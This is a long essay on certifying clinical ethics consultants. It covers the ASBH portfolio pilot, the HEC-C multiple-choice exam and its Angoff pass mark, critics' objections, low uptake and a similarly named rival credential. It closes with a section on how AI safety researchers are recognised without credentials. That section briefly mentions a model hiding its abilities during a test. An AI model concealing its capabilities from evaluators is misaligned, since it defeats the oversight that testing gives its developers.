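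In an interview for *Is individual qualified to perform clinical ethics consults?* (2014), Fins called the portfolio "a proxy for board eligibility". Ethics consultation had no accredited programmes like the residencies that qualify doctors for a board examination, so somebody had to decide each person's eligibility individually. The portfolio was therefore a practice route. The emergency medicine board had counted doctors' hours to decide who could sit its examination, but the ethics task force wanted to read each candidate's work, which gives reviewers far more discretion.

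The plan asked for a master's degree in a relevant discipline, but John Gallagher, an ethicist whose comments appear alongside Repenshek's, complained that it specified no training in ethics. He thought doctors with "incidental training in ethics" would replace the professionally trained ethicists who had helped create the field. His worry was understandable, since seven of the twelve designers were physicians. But requiring formal ethics training would have excluded many experienced consultants, and the task force chose to accommodate them.

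The Hastings Center's account of the process mentions no exemption for senior consultants, and practitioners seem to have assumed there would be none. Susan McCarthy, who directed clinical ethics for a Wisconsin hospital group, asked what would motivate experienced consultants to assemble a portfolio and take an oral exam. She pointed out that people who consult as part of a team, on top of another job, might not have enough cases. New graduates might want the attestation but didn't yet have the experience.

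### What 23 portfolios showed

ASBH tried out the portfolio with money from two foundations. Applicants sent letters of intent, and the organisers chose among them, supposedly at random. Bayley was suspicious of the draw because about a dozen people, apparently from her own hospital group, had sent letters, and all five chosen were men. She doesn't say how many of the dozen were women, but if half were, a fair draw would have produced five men less than 1 per cent of the time.

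*A Pilot Evaluation of Portfolios for Quality Attestation of Clinical Ethics Consultants* (Fins, Kodish and colleagues, 2016) evaluated 23 portfolios, concluded that the method was feasible, and reported "a reasonably wide distribution of scores". The spread is mildly encouraging, because reviewers who were just being polite to colleagues would have given nearly everyone a high mark. But scores could also vary widely because reviewers disagreed about what good work looks like. To rule that out, one would need to know whether different reviewers gave the same portfolio similar scores.

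Fins told Relias Media that the pilot had achieved "concurrence between reviewers", without giving a figure. Magnus was more cautious in *Finding the Right Tools for Assessing Quality of Clinical Ethics Consultation*, an editorial in the journal that published the pilot. He noted that the pilot's evaluators had been trained inconsistently, and doubted that reviewers would ever agree on fine-grained scores.

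His doubts came largely from a separate project at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which had developed a tool for scoring the written records of ethics consultations. Reliability between raters was 43 per cent when they used a four-point scale and 74 per cent when they chose between pass and fail. More training improved agreement.

If those percentages are the share of records on which two raters agreed, even the higher one is less impressive than it looks, because raters agree on some records by chance. Two raters who each passed half the records at random would agree 50 per cent of the time. If each passed 80 per cent at random, they would agree 68 per cent of the time, almost as often as the trained raters did. At 74 per cent agreement, about one candidate in four would also pass with one reviewer and fail with another. A board could send those cases to a third reviewer, at further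 expense, but a founder who failed on a split decision would have good grounds to complain.

Magnus also thought the task force had perhaps been wrong to decide so early who had passed. Candidates told they had failed would be reluctant to come back for the oral examination. Without them, nobody could check the reviewers' judgement in the obvious way, by seeing whether people with weak portfolios also did badly in person. Emergency medicine's oral examination results have the same gap.

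The pilot also provides little evidence about the field's leaders. Eleven of the task force's twelve members are among the pilot report's thirteen authors. They could hardly have submitted their own portfolios to a process they were running, so the people with the best claim to be founders probably went unassessed.

### Why ASBH did not expand the portfolio

The pilot's organisers considered it a success, and no published result showed that the portfolio couldn't work. Money seems to have been the main obstacle. Fins told Relias Media that a national standard was "a political and financial challenge" as well as a methodological one, because it wasn't clear who would fund the process or whether consultants would pay for it.

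ASBH then surveyed everyone it could identify as a current or potential ethics consultant, both to learn whether they would want a voluntary certification and to conduct a job analysis. The society's officers also wanted a programme that would meet the criteria of the National Commission for Certifying Agencies. A portfolio would have needed consistent scoring to qualify, and the pilot had not shown that this was possible.

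The certification ASBH launched in 2018 uses a multiple-choice exam. Brummett and Muaygil (2021), in *Phenomenology, Saudi Arabia, and an argument for the standardization of clinical ethics*, attribute that format to the budget rather than to a belief that multiple-choice questions adequately measure a consultant's work. They say ethicists have suggested adding a portfolio to later versions.

A rough calculation shows why the budget mattered. If two reviewers spend four hours each on a portfolio and two examiners spend an hour each on the oral examination, each candidate takes ten hours of expert time. A thousand candidates would take 10,000 hours, or more than five people working full-time for a year, and the experts best able to do this work also have patients and students. A multiple-choice examination takes a lot of expert time to write, but a computer can then mark a thousand papers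 with almost no further expert time.

### Whether there is any expertise to certify

Some critics thought the whole effort was misconceived. Giles Scofield, a lawyer, had argued since the early 1990s that nobody could be an expert in ethics the way a cardiologist is an expert in hearts. Moral philosophers do not agree on what makes an action right. According to this argument, if there is no agreed answer, nobody can show that a consultant is right more often than the patient's sister, and a credential would lend false authority to one person's opinions.

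H. Tristram Engelhardt, a philosopher and physician, made a related point, which Jeffrey Bishop and colleagues took up. As Brummett and Muaygil report it, ethicists claim general expertise in moral questions but deny having any moral authority in the case before them. If they have no such authority, it is hard to say what they are certified to do.

Bishop and colleagues think consultants escape this problem by becoming experts in procedure. A consultant learns to define the question, consult everyone involved, look for the patient's stated wishes and make a recommendation. She is then judged on whether she followed the steps. Bishop and colleagues cite an account of a consultation in which the ethicist joined midway, mostly listened, and never gave a clear recommendation. Some commentators doubted that it was an ethics consultation. A reviewer using the task force's list of required elements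 would probably have marked the consultation down for the missing recommendation, even if the family had found it more useful than advice.

They also object that scoring tools create an "epistemological circuit", in which experts design an instrument that is then used to confirm their expertise. They were writing about a tool for improving consultation notes, but the objection applies more strongly to a portfolio scored by the people who wrote the standard. This is the problem of who certifies the first certifiers, and a better form doesn't solve it.

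Brummett and Muaygil reply that Bishop and colleagues offer a false choice, because consultants can follow a procedure and still attend to the particular patient. Under the 1998 report's successor, consultants are supposed to help people reach agreement within the range of ethically acceptable options, so they need to know what that range is. The documents behind the later examination contain definite moral claims, for example that clinicians have no ethical duty to provide treatment that won't benefit the patient. Brummett and Muaygil also point out that when Bishop and colleagues describe good consultation, they list a fairly detailed process themselves. This last point seems right, though Brummett and Muaygil both support credentialing and draw some of their evidence from their own experience of ethics services.

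The no-expertise objection proves less than Scofield wanted. A consultant needs to know who may legally decide for an unconscious patient, whether a doctor has explained the prognosis in words the family understood, and how to run a meeting when two brothers aren't speaking to each other. People can be bad at any of this whatever the correct moral theory is, and a credential could help identify them. The objection is much stronger when reviewers have to score the moral advice itself, because a candidate's mark may then depend on whether the reviewer shares her views.

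Reviewers may not even agree on whether she should have given advice. Nicholas Kockler, another of the Catholic ethicists who commented with Repenshek, wrote that his institution saw consultation more as coaching than as advising, and that others saw it the opposite way. *Who am I to Say?* (Frush and Curlin, 2026) argues that consultants should be trained to give directive counsel. The portfolio's philosophy statement at least showed a candidate's approach. It also had to address areas of controversy in the field, which led Notini (2018) to ask, in *Philosophy of Healthcare Ethics Practice Statements*, whether there can be norms amid controversy.

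Autumn Fiester made a narrower criticism that is harder to answer. In *'Quality Attestation' and the Risk of the False Positive*, she accepts that the process could assess a candidate's ethical analysis well, but thinks it was very unlikely to be able to assess value-neutrality or conflict resolution, which the task force also listed as essential. Hospitals might then trust an attested consultant in situations that require skills nobody had tested.

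Many of the people who pass could lack an essential skill. Suppose the process perfectly identifies people who are good at analysis, and 80 per cent of them are neutral and 80 per cent are good at resolving conflict, independently of each other. Then 36 per cent of the people who pass lack at least one of these skills. Fiester recommended that the task force say precisely which skills it could confirm and admit which it couldn't. This would be easy to do, and a board could do the same for founders by certifying them only for the part of the work that their record covers.

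### Reviewing a founder's work

Founders may do worse than recent graduates on a written examination. A portfolio avoids this disadvantage and lets assessors judge the work founders did with real patients.

Reviewing time is a smaller problem if a board reviews only its founders. Reviewing thirty founders at ten hours each would take 300 hours, which is less than a week of work for each of a dozen reviewers. But newcomers facing a written examination might ask why the founders got to choose their own questions.

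That complaint would have some substance, because a candidate who chooses the cases will choose good ones. A consultant who has mishandled half of her 60 cases can still fill a portfolio with twelve sound consultations. If reviewers drew six of the 60 at random, the chance that all six were sound would be about 1 per cent. Random selection needs a complete list of cases from the hospital, which is a nuisance, but it shows reviewers her usual work rather than her best. A founder's famous case may also be a poor guide to how he handles ordinary disagreements. Repenshek suggested that the shorter case descriptions should concentrate on the routine problems that consultants see most often.

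A founder may also struggle to show that the work he submits is his own. The task force accepted cases that a candidate had co-led and notes that he had co-written, which was reasonable in a field where teams do most of the consulting. But a senior consultant with a training programme might submit a case that a trainee had largely handled. Another might have no recent cases because he has spent the past decade writing books and chairing committees. A board would have to decide whether to certify him for his past contributions without recent evidence of his ability.

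Somebody then has to review the founder. Birgitta Mackiewicz, director of ethics at a Catholic hospital in Illinois, thought that ASBH's hundreds of members gave it a large pool of unbiased examiners. She was less hopeful about Catholic health care ethics, where many people had trained in the same programmes and many had taught or mentored one another. Most young fields are more like Catholic health care ethics. A former student asked to review the founder may need his reference for her next job. Excluding students and co-authors helps, but in a field of a hundred people it may leave mainly the founder's rivals and people who don't know the subject.

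Removing names would be of limited help because the portfolio contained a curriculum vitae and letters of evaluation, which would identify almost any founder. A reviewer who has just read that the candidate wrote the standard textbook may be generous about a thin case discussion. Reviewers could score the cases before seeing anything else, though some would recognise a well-known case or a familiar style. The letters are also a problem because eminent people can usually get other eminent people to write them. Magnus, who had to evaluate trainees and colleagues at Stanford, warned that the data on peer and mentor evaluation of physicians "should give pause".

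A board that wants evidence less dependent on reputation could ask the nurses, doctors and families at a randomly chosen consultation how the consultant did. Most of them will never have heard of his book. They can't judge every part of the analysis, and a family may dislike a consultant who was right, but they know whether he listened and whether the meeting settled anything, two things Fiester thought a portfolio would miss.

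## The certification examination in bioethics and the senior consultants who declined it

The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH) replaced its portfolio with an examination for a new credential, Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified (HEC-C). Every applicant had to pass the examination, with no waiver for the senior consultants who had built the field. But consultants could work without the credential, so a founder who disliked the examination could ignore it.

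### How ASBH set the entry requirements

In 2016 ASBH appointed thirteen people to find out whether consultants wanted a certification and to carry out a job analysis. ASBH's *HCEC Certification Task Force* lists among them Martin Smith, who had helped design the portfolio, and Carol Bayley, who had doubted the fairness of its pilot. The task force finished in spring 2017, and that July the society's board agreed to appoint a certification commission. ASBH's *Call for HCEC Certification Commission Members* (2017) invited three to five consultants to join, alongside one member of the public. The commission had a year to hire a testing company, recruit question writers, decide who was eligible and plan the first sitting of an "entry-level exam".

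Consultants rated each area of their work for importance and frequency, and the ratings determined each area's share of the questions. According to ASBH's *Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified (HEC-C) Examination Candidate Handbook* (2020), assessing a case accounts for 32 per cent of the questions, analysing it for 28 per cent, and evaluating and improving the ethics service for 13 per cent, leaving 27 per cent for the process of consultation.

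The commission opened applications in June 2018 to anyone with a bachelor's degree and 400 hours of clinical ethics experience in the previous four years. *The Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified Program* (Antommaria, Feudtner and colleagues, 2020) gives the commission's reasons for these requirements. In a 2016–2017 workforce survey, most respondents' highest degree was a bachelor's. About three-quarters spent a quarter of their time or less on consultation, and 58 per cent did ten or fewer formal consultations a year. The commission had little evidence that degrees or caseloads predict good consulting, so it set requirements that most people already doing the work could meet.

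Another survey gives a very different picture. In autumn 2020, Wasserman, Brummett and Navin (2023), in *It's Worth What You Can Sell It for*, surveyed clinical ethicists through a professional email list. Of the 129 who gave their education, 105 had a doctorate of some kind and only one had stopped at a bachelor's degree. Wasserman and colleagues acknowledge that people on the list were more academic than consultants in general. A commission that had treated them as typical could easily have required a master's degree.

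The experience requirement is also light. Four hundred hours over four years is about two hours a week, whereas the emergency medicine board had asked for 7,000 hours from doctors who qualified through practice. In Baylor College of Medicine's *What makes a ‘good’ clinical ethicist?*, the ethicist Trevor Bibler objects that the figure was based on how much time the average consultant spends on the work, about 100 hours a year, rather than how long it takes to become good at it. The criticism is fair, though nobody seems to know how long that takes.

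These rules required hardly any training of anyone, so founders who lacked training needed neither a practice route nor a waiver. The four-year limit could exclude someone who had left the field, but the commission counted teaching, policy writing and committee work as experience, so most founders who were still active could probably qualify.

Alexander Kon, who was president of ASBH when the HEC-C launched, expected its requirements to tighten in stages. According to *First Steps*, Dudzinski's 2020 editorial on the dispute over the credential, he compared it with the certification in hospice and palliative medicine, which began with candidates of very mixed training and after more than a decade required an accredited fellowship. Dudzinski agreed that the liberal requirements would not last. ASBH's 2021 application form still asked for 400 hours in four years. In August 2026 the programme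 required documented practice but no particular course of study, according to Fox's *One Letter Apart*. After eight years, then, the HEC-C still works like a practice route with no closing date.

### The question writers

The commission hired Scantron, a testing company, and recruited volunteers to write the questions. Several subject experts reviewed each question, and its writer had to cite a standard work in the field to justify the correct answer. Scantron checked the wording, for example to make sure the wrong answers were about as long and complicated as the right one. The examination has 110 multiple-choice questions, including ten trial questions that don't count towards the score.

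After each sitting, Scantron looks for questions that candidates with high total scores tend to get wrong. Experts then decide whether to keep each question, drop it or accept a second answer. This is a good way to catch a single question that only one school's graduates can answer, because strong candidates from elsewhere will miss it. It works less well if many questions favour the same school, since that school's graduates will then have the highest totals and the questions will appear sound.

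The founders' opinions also enter the exam through the list of standard works. In a young field, the founders wrote many of these works, and a question writer who follows the rules will treat their content as correct. Antommaria and colleagues acknowledge complaints that the commission didn't use a formal consensus process to choose the works, and say that it may consider better ways of choosing them.

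No published record seems to show whether the people who wrote the first examination ever took it. The commission says it was guided by the accrediting body's standards, which would have barred anyone with access to the questions from taking the examination for a reasonable period. Some prominent consultants may therefore have missed the first sittings because they were helping with them. At least one founding commissioner, Daniel Davis, held the credential by 2023, according to Relias Media's *Task Force Aims to Grow HEC-C Program*. Under the published rules, the only way to get the credential is to pass the examination, so he presumably took a later version, but the article doesn't give the date.

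The commission planned to seek accreditation from the National Commission for Certifying Agencies (NCCA) in 2020. The programme is now accredited, according to *Certification*, an entry in the occupational database My Next Move. Under the NCCA's Standard 8, the commission can no longer excuse a founder from the examination.

### Setting the pass mark by the Angoff method

The commission sets the cut score by a version of the Angoff method, which many certification boards use. For each question, every judge on a panel of experts estimates what proportion of only just competent candidates would answer correctly. If three judges estimate 60, 70 and 80 per cent, the average is 70 per cent, and the question adds 0.7 of a mark to the cut score.

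With *J* judges and *N* questions, and with *p*ᵢⱼ for judge *j*'s estimate on question *i*, the cut score is:

(1/*J*) × Σᵢ Σⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ

If the estimates average 70 per cent over 100 questions, the initial pass mark is 70. The commission then adjusts it for measurement error. Because some versions of the examination are harder than others, the commission also converts marks to a common scale on which 500 is a pass.

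Under the Angoff method, every candidate can pass. This is sensible, since a board that passed the top 70 per cent each year would fail competent people in a strong year and pass incompetent ones in a weak year. But the judges have to imagine a barely competent candidate, and in a new field they will tend to picture their own trainees, because those are the beginners they have met.

Suppose all the judges come from one school, and ten of the 100 questions cover a method taught only there. The school's trainees learn it in their first month, so the judges expect 90 per cent of barely competent candidates to get these questions right, which adds 9 marks to the cut score. A candidate trained elsewhere, who has never heard of the method and guesses among four answers, can expect 2.5 marks from these questions.

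If the judges expect 70 per cent success on the other 90 questions, those add 63 marks and the cut score is 72. The table compares two barely competent candidates who are equally good at everything except the school's method. It treats the answers as independent and leaves out the adjustment for measurement error.

| | Trained at the school | Trained elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Expected marks on the ten method questions | 9 | 2.5 |
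| Expected marks on the other 90 | 63 | 63 |
| Expected total | 72 | 65.5 |
| Chance of passing at 72 | 54% | 9% |

A candidate from elsewhere would need to average 77 per cent on the general questions to expect a pass, while a graduate of the school would need 70.

More careful judges would not solve this. Suppose they realise that half of all barely competent candidates have never met the method, and lower their estimate for those ten questions to 57.5 per cent. The cut score falls to about 69. The outsider's chance of passing rises to 26 per cent and the insider's to 78 per cent, which widens the gap between them. The board has to remove the questions or show that every competent consultant ought to know the method.

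A candidate who fails the HEC-C can appeal, but ASBH does not let candidates challenge the passing point. This is reasonable for a mature examination, since otherwise everyone who narrowly failed would challenge it. But in a new field, a consultant who thinks the judges have mistaken their own habits for competence then has to argue with them in public.

### Klugman and the STADA question

Craig Klugman, who had worked and studied in bioethics for 20 years and had been involved with ethics services at six hospitals, declined to take the examination in 2018. In July, in *Certifying Clinical Ethics*, he had asked how examiners could choose among the methods that different institutions teach for handling a consultation. The Department of Veterans Affairs uses CASES, and Loyola University Chicago offers ACES. The lawyer Nancy Dubler had developed a form of bioethics mediation, and the American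 Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH), which runs the examination, favoured facilitation. These methods share many steps but differ, for example, on how directive a consultant should be.

ASBH then emailed its members a link to 15 sample questions. Klugman recounts in *Credentialing Exam is A Battle for Power and Soul of Bioethics* that he got 13 right. One of the two he missed asked for an effective mediation strategy to help a family member make decisions for a patient. Two of the four answers involved STADA and the other two involved CECP, neither of which he had heard of. He rejected the correct answer, which suggested that STADA might mean "Sit down, tell me about Mama, admire, discuss, ask", as sexist and condescending.

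Klugman searched the literature and found STADA only in connection with one institution's approach to mediation, described in a book by a well-known New York-area ethicist. A colleague told him CECP came from the same programme. He concluded that the examination was about who would control the field, and that consultants would have to learn one school's vocabulary to count as qualified.

He also objected to questions that asked what a consultant should do first, because consultants do the steps in different orders, or do two at once, depending on their training and their hospital. His other wrong answer was about a legal distinction that he would normally look up or ask a lawyer on the team about, and he complained that the questions assumed everyone works alone. He thought essays and conversation would test ethical reasoning better, but admitted that they take far longer to mark.

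One such question does limited harm to a candidate's score. On the assumptions above, it adds 0.9 of a mark to the cut score but only 0.25 to an outsider's score, leaving the outsider about two-thirds of a mark worse off. Klugman's 13 out of 15 would have been a comfortable pass on most examinations. Such a question does more harm as a published sample, because senior consultants use the samples to judge whether the examiners know the field. An experienced consultant who doesn't recognise the right answer may reasonably doubt the rest of the examination.

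He wasn't alone in worrying about mediation. In the 2020 commentary *You Kids Get off My Ethics Lawn!*, May, a self-described curmudgeon, argues against credentialing individual consultants. According to Dudzinski, May objected to testing people on content the field had not yet agreed on, and thought the examination might favour mediation over equally accepted methods. Dudzinski concedes the point but doubts that such a varied field will ever agree enough, and would rather start the examination and improve it later.

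### The commission's defence

Felicia Cohn, who chaired the commission, said that the programme's content was "not based on any institution's process, course of study, or program", as quoted in Relias Media's *Update on National Certification for Individuals Who Perform Ethics Consults*, and pointed to the job analysis as its source. This answers only half of Klugman's complaint, because a job analysis can show that consultants mediate between family members, but not whose account of mediation a question writer should treat as correct.

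Antommaria and colleagues defend the "what would you do first" format as established, and promise that the commission will act if those questions perform badly. They argue that multiple choice is more valid, reliable and defensible than the alternatives. With essays or live assessments, candidates may not face the same content, markers may disagree and fees would rise. They also doubt tests that use simulated patients, because raters using the existing tools for ethics consultation do not agree consistently. They would welcome a better way of testing communication and reasoning.

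Their case for consistency is strong, particularly since the portfolio's reviewers had trouble with scoring. Their case that the examination measures good consultation is weaker, because they offer no evidence that people who score higher do better with patients and families. When Klugman wrote ethics questions of this kind for a medical school, the review committee repeatedly remarked that they were hard to write because nuance mattered so much. Consultants with different training are likely to read those nuances differently.

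### What the first candidates thought

Claire Horner and three other ethicists took the examination early to support the effort and to offer honest criticism. Horner, Childress and colleagues (2020) report in *What the HEC-C?* on the programme's first year and on preparing for the test as a group. They describe its goal as modest, an entry-level standard of experience, knowledge and skill, and warn against treating a pass as proof of high proficiency. They also found a gap in the eligibility rules. Dudzinski quotes them as saying that someone who sits on an ethics committee, teaches and writes policy could collect 400 hours without ever doing a consultation.

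In an interview for *More Than 300 Clinical Ethicists Have Earned HEC-C Credential* (2020), Horner called the examination a good first step but said hospitals should not yet use it to predict how well someone will consult. It doesn't assess empathy, efficiency or communication. Some job advertisements already required it. She thought this could be dangerous because the examination seemed to set only a minimum threshold of ethics knowledge, which isn't enough to show that someone is a competent consultant. According to the interview, many expert consultants had not taken it. Horner's co-author Sophia Fantus had taken it in the second year of a fellowship, just before looking for work. She said some employers wanted and expected the certificate, while others didn't seem to value it much.

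In November 2018, 138 people took the first examination and 136 passed. The candidates may have been unusually able, since early volunteers included members of established ethics programmes, or the pass mark may have been low. Either way, the bias that Klugman suspected can't have caused more than two candidates to fail, though it could have affected who applied.

Nearly everyone passes the examination, so a famous consultant gains little by passing, and if she fails, people will talk about it. Lesser-known consultants have much more to gain, because a hospital that has never heard of them can see from a pass that they have met some standard.

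ASBH's advertising made the difficulty worse. At launch, the commission told consultants on its website that the credential "affirms your expertise, competence, and skillset". Cohn acknowledged in Relias Media's *Certification Now Possible for Clinical Ethics Consultants* that leaders with many years of experience might see no need for a test of fundamental knowledge, but said that certification would provide evidence of their expertise. An entry-level examination can't provide that evidence. Dudzinski reports a practical criticism from Giles Scofield, the lawyer who had long denied that ethics experts exist. Scofield argued that the commission wanted to attract candidates by promising a competitive advantage, but that honesty about the credential's limits might put them off. He also worried that employers would assume that uncertified consultants were unqualified.

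ASBH's *Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified Program* now describes the credential more cautiously, as "affirming basic competence". This wording is more accurate, but it gives senior consultants even less reason to want the credential. Several commentators have suggested offering both a basic and an advanced certificate. The advanced one would match the founders' standing, but the commission would need a way to assess advanced skill.

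### How many consultants took it

Relias Media puts the number of ethics consultants in the United States at more than 27,000, citing a national study led by Ellen Fox. The credential's growth looks like this:

| | Certified | Share of 27,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Early figure, from 225 applications | 209 | 0.8% |
| August 2020 | over 300 | 1.1% |
| June 2023 | 779 | 2.9% |
| 2 August 2026 | 1,010 in the public directory | 3.7% |

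The total rose by roughly 170 a year between August 2020 and June 2023 and by about 70 a year after that, so growth seems to have slowed. But the later rate probably understates the number of new holders. The earlier total of 779 included everyone who had ever earned the credential, while the later one comes from a directory, which may leave out people whose certificates have lapsed. Certificates last five years, and the first ones started to expire in late 2023.

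The low percentages also depend on who counts as a consultant. The 27,000 presumably include many people, such as nurses, who help with a few cases a year on top of another job and may never have thought of themselves as members of the profession. The 133 respondents to Wasserman and colleagues' survey were mostly attached to teaching hospitals and averaged 16 years of consulting. Of these, 38 already held the credential in autumn 2020, and another 29 planned to get it within a year.

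By 2023 ASBH was concerned enough to set up a task force on expanding the programme. Davis, its chair, said the task force wanted to understand why some long-standing consultants were declining certification, and was conducting surveys and interviews. It doesn't seem to have published the findings.

The other evidence on why senior consultants declined is anecdotal. Bibler, who supported the programme and was about to take the examination himself, knew ethicists he considered experts who would not apply because they disagreed with the process. Horner said only that experts had stayed away for various reasons. These remarks and Cohn's suggest that consultants declined because they objected to the examination or believed their experience made it unnecessary, but nobody has reported how common either reason is.

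The task force surveyed 134 certification holders in late 2022 about what they had gained. About half said that their employer had paid some or all of the fees, and a quarter had received time off to prepare for and take the examination. Twenty-three said that a supervisor had commended them for the certification in a performance review. Only 10 per cent had received a raise, a promotion or both after certification, and some of those might have been promoted anyway.

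Wasserman and colleagues likewise found that the credential did not significantly predict pay after controlling for experience and clinical doctorates. They had salary figures for only about 60 people, so they could have missed a modest effect. Each additional year of experience was associated with about $2,700 more in annual salary.

### A rival with nearly the same name

In August 2026 Ellen Fox, who holds the HEC-C, described coming across the initials HCEC-C, which she first took for a typing error. The American Institute of Health Care Professionals (AIHCP), a private provider of continuing education, uses them for its Certified Health Care Ethics Consultant credential. The two credentials are even easier to confuse because the body behind the HEC-C is called the HCEC Certification Commission.

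The two credentials have similar names but little else in common. Candidates can qualify for the newer one, the HCEC-C, by completing an education programme of at least 200 hours, which AIHCP also sells, according to its *Health Care Ethics Consultant Certification*. AIHCP's *Health Care Ethics Consultant Continuing Education Program* includes a 50-hour course for $175. In Fox's comparison, AIHCP requires no initial practice hours, and the only tests she could find were open-book examinations at the end of its courses. She found no job analysis, no formally set pass mark and no independent accreditation. To renew, HEC-C holders must practise, be re-examined or do both, while HCEC-C holders can rely on continuing education.

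Fox has an interest in her own credential's reputation, but her comparison uses public information that anyone can check. Her main point is that a hospital manager reading a CV would need to know all this to tell the two apart. Even people who promote the HEC-C may not have noticed its rival. Chaplaincy Innovation Lab's *Ethics Training*, a listing for the November 2026 examination, calls the HEC-C "the only certification of its kind".

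Nobody licenses clinical ethics consultants as such in the United States, so no licensing board polices the titles they use. ASBH owns trademarks in HEC-C, the full title it stands for, and the commission's name. Fox declines to say whether AIHCP's name infringes them, and notes that lawsuits are slow, expensive and uncertain. She would rather have hospitals specify which certifications they accept, as many already do with resuscitation training cards.

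AIHCP's rival credential has so far attracted almost nobody. Fox found one person in its public directory on 2 August 2026, although information about the credential had been online since at least 2024. Holders choose whether to be listed, so there may be more. In psychoanalysis and emergency medicine, practitioners excluded by the main body turned to other organisations for recognition. AIHCP's credential has no such group to draw on, and Fox could not find the names of any board that runs it. Employers also have no eminent consultant's reputation to rely on when judging its value.

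Reputable people support the HEC-C, but an employer who sees only the letters may not know that. Because many leading consultants have declined it, ASBH has to explain the credential to each hospital, and a similar name makes that harder.

### Abstention, weak demand and cost

There are too few senior consultants for their absence to directly explain why fewer than 4 per cent of consultants are certified. If 500 eminent abstainers became certified, the certified share would rise from 3.7 to 5.6 per cent. Their abstention could matter much more if it discouraged others from applying, as in the earlier example of famous abstainers with followers, but nobody has measured that effect here.

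Wasserman and colleagues' survey suggests that the field's insiders did not generally boycott the credential. Two years after the launch, half of their respondents had it or planned to get it within a year, while only about 1 per cent of consultants nationally held it. The survey reached well-connected ethicists, and those interested in professional status were perhaps more likely to reply. Even so, the credential was most popular among the people who knew most about the dispute over it. Part-time consultants, who make up much of the workforce and had probably never heard of Klugman, had barely taken it up.

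Employers had given the senior consultants little reason to seek certification. Paula Goodman-Crews, who helped run bioethics for Kaiser Permanente in Southern California, had been through dozens of inspections by the Joint Commission, the hospital accreditor, and couldn't remember an inspector ever asking about ethics consultants' qualifications. Hospitals also can't bill insurers for a consultation. Klugman argued in July 2018 that a certification means something only if employers require it and pay for it, and he cited the public health examination as a warning. More than 6,000 people had reportedly taken it in its first ten years, but he could find no employer asking for it in a job advertisement.

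By 2023 some hospitals were listing the HEC-C as preferred in their job advertisements, and Chris Feudtner, who then chaired the commission, said that some health systems could not create a post without a credential to attach to it. But a preference in a few advertisements won't persuade someone who already has a job and does ten consultations a year to take the exam.

Cost matters mainly to unpaid consultants. In 2021 the fee was $450 for ASBH members and $650 for others, and candidates could take the three-hour examination at home. For a full-time ethicist on the survey's average salary of about $143,000, the member's fee is 0.3 per cent of a year's pay, and the employer will often cover it. Among respondents who had taken or planned to take the examination, 39 answered the question about reimbursement, and 35 of them had been reimbursed or expected to be. But about a quarter of the whole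 sample were not paid for their ethics work. Wasserman and colleagues report that paid ethicists were 2.83 times as likely as unpaid ones to have the credential or plan to get it. This fits the view that employers' support matters most, though people who want a career in ethics will be more likely both to find paid work and to get certified.

Weak demand is therefore the better explanation for the low total, though cost also contributes where employers don't pay. The founders' abstention may still have weakened demand. Senior ethicists often run their hospital's consultation service, and an administrator deciding whether to require the HEC-C will probably ask them. A director who has declined the examination is unlikely to recommend requiring it for employment, because that would invite questions about her own position.

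The task force's interviews could help separate these explanations if ASBH published them with a count of the reasons consultants gave. If most long-standing consultants said their hospitals had never asked for the credential, ASBH would do best to persuade hospitals to ask for it. If most said they distrusted the questions, ASBH could invite some of them to help choose the reference works and sit on the panel that sets the cut score, though it would then have to bar them from taking the examination for a while.

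## How AI safety expertise is recognised without a credential

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behaviour their developers did not intend. Some researchers examine the inner workings of models, some test models for dangerous abilities, and others study what companies and governments should do about the results. As of December 2026, there seems to be no recognised body that certifies individuals as competent in this work, and so no examination like the one senior ethics consultants could decline.

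Some existing certificates sound like AI safety credentials. BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses in AI safety, gives a certificate to people who finish one. The International Association of Privacy Professionals examines candidates for a certification in AI governance, and ISACA, an association of information-systems auditors, offers one in AI audit to people who already hold an established auditing qualification. These two certifications mainly serve people who help organisations follow the law and manage the AI products they use. Somebody could pass either examination without being able to tell whether a model was hiding its abilities during a test.

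### Who does the sorting

In practice, employers decide who counts as an AI safety researcher. The main ones are the safety teams of AI companies, government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and a few non-profits. They mostly rely on interviews, work tests and past projects. Anthropic's advertisements have commonly asked for a bachelor's degree in a related field or equivalent experience. A hiring manager can find out in an afternoon whether a candidate writes good code. It takes much longer to learn whether she chooses good research problems, so employers rely on the judgment of people who have worked with her.

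Many newcomers meet established researchers through fellowships. MATS, one of the best known, pairs beginners with mentors for a few months, and the mentors largely choose their own fellows. Grants support people who have no employer. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025) is the field's largest philanthropic funder. The Long-Term Future Fund makes smaller grants, which a handful of fund managers approve.

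Publication is more open. The big machine-learning conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, so a beginner can in principle get a fair reading. But a lot of safety research appears on company websites and forums, where readers see the author's name before they read. The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for technical work, lets only approved members post directly. Anyone can post on its sister site, LessWrong, and somebody may then promote the post to the Alignment Forum.

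A researcher who has held a fellowship, a grant and a job appears to have passed three separate checks. That record is stronger evidence for an employer if the people who made those decisions formed their own opinions. Suppose 30 of 100 applicants are capable, and each check passes 80 per cent of the capable and 20 per cent of the rest. Of those who pass, 63 per cent are capable after one check and 96 per cent after three independent checks. But if the grant-maker and the employer both relied on the fellowship mentor's opinion, the figure is still 63 per cent. The real figure presumably lies in between, and nobody seems to have measured it.

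The field's small size makes independent opinions harder to find. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* repeats a documentary's claim that fewer than 200 people focus specifically on AI safety. That looks too low, since a single January 2026 paper on auditing AI companies has 48 authors. But even in a field several times larger, most senior people would know each other.

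### Founders without degrees

Two of the field's most influential founders have no degree. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who attended neither high school nor university, co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 and started LessWrong in 2009. For years his institute was one of very few places that paid people to work on AI safety, so its staff had a large say in who could do so full-time. Chris Olah, who left university without graduating, helped create the study of what happens inside neural networks, edited *Distill*, a journal that published such work, and co-founded Anthropic.

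Other founders have doctorates in neighbouring subjects. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who had worked at OpenAI, set up the Alignment Research Center in 2021. Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI researcher, led its evaluations team, which became the non-profit METR. METR tests advanced models and now examines the companies that build them.

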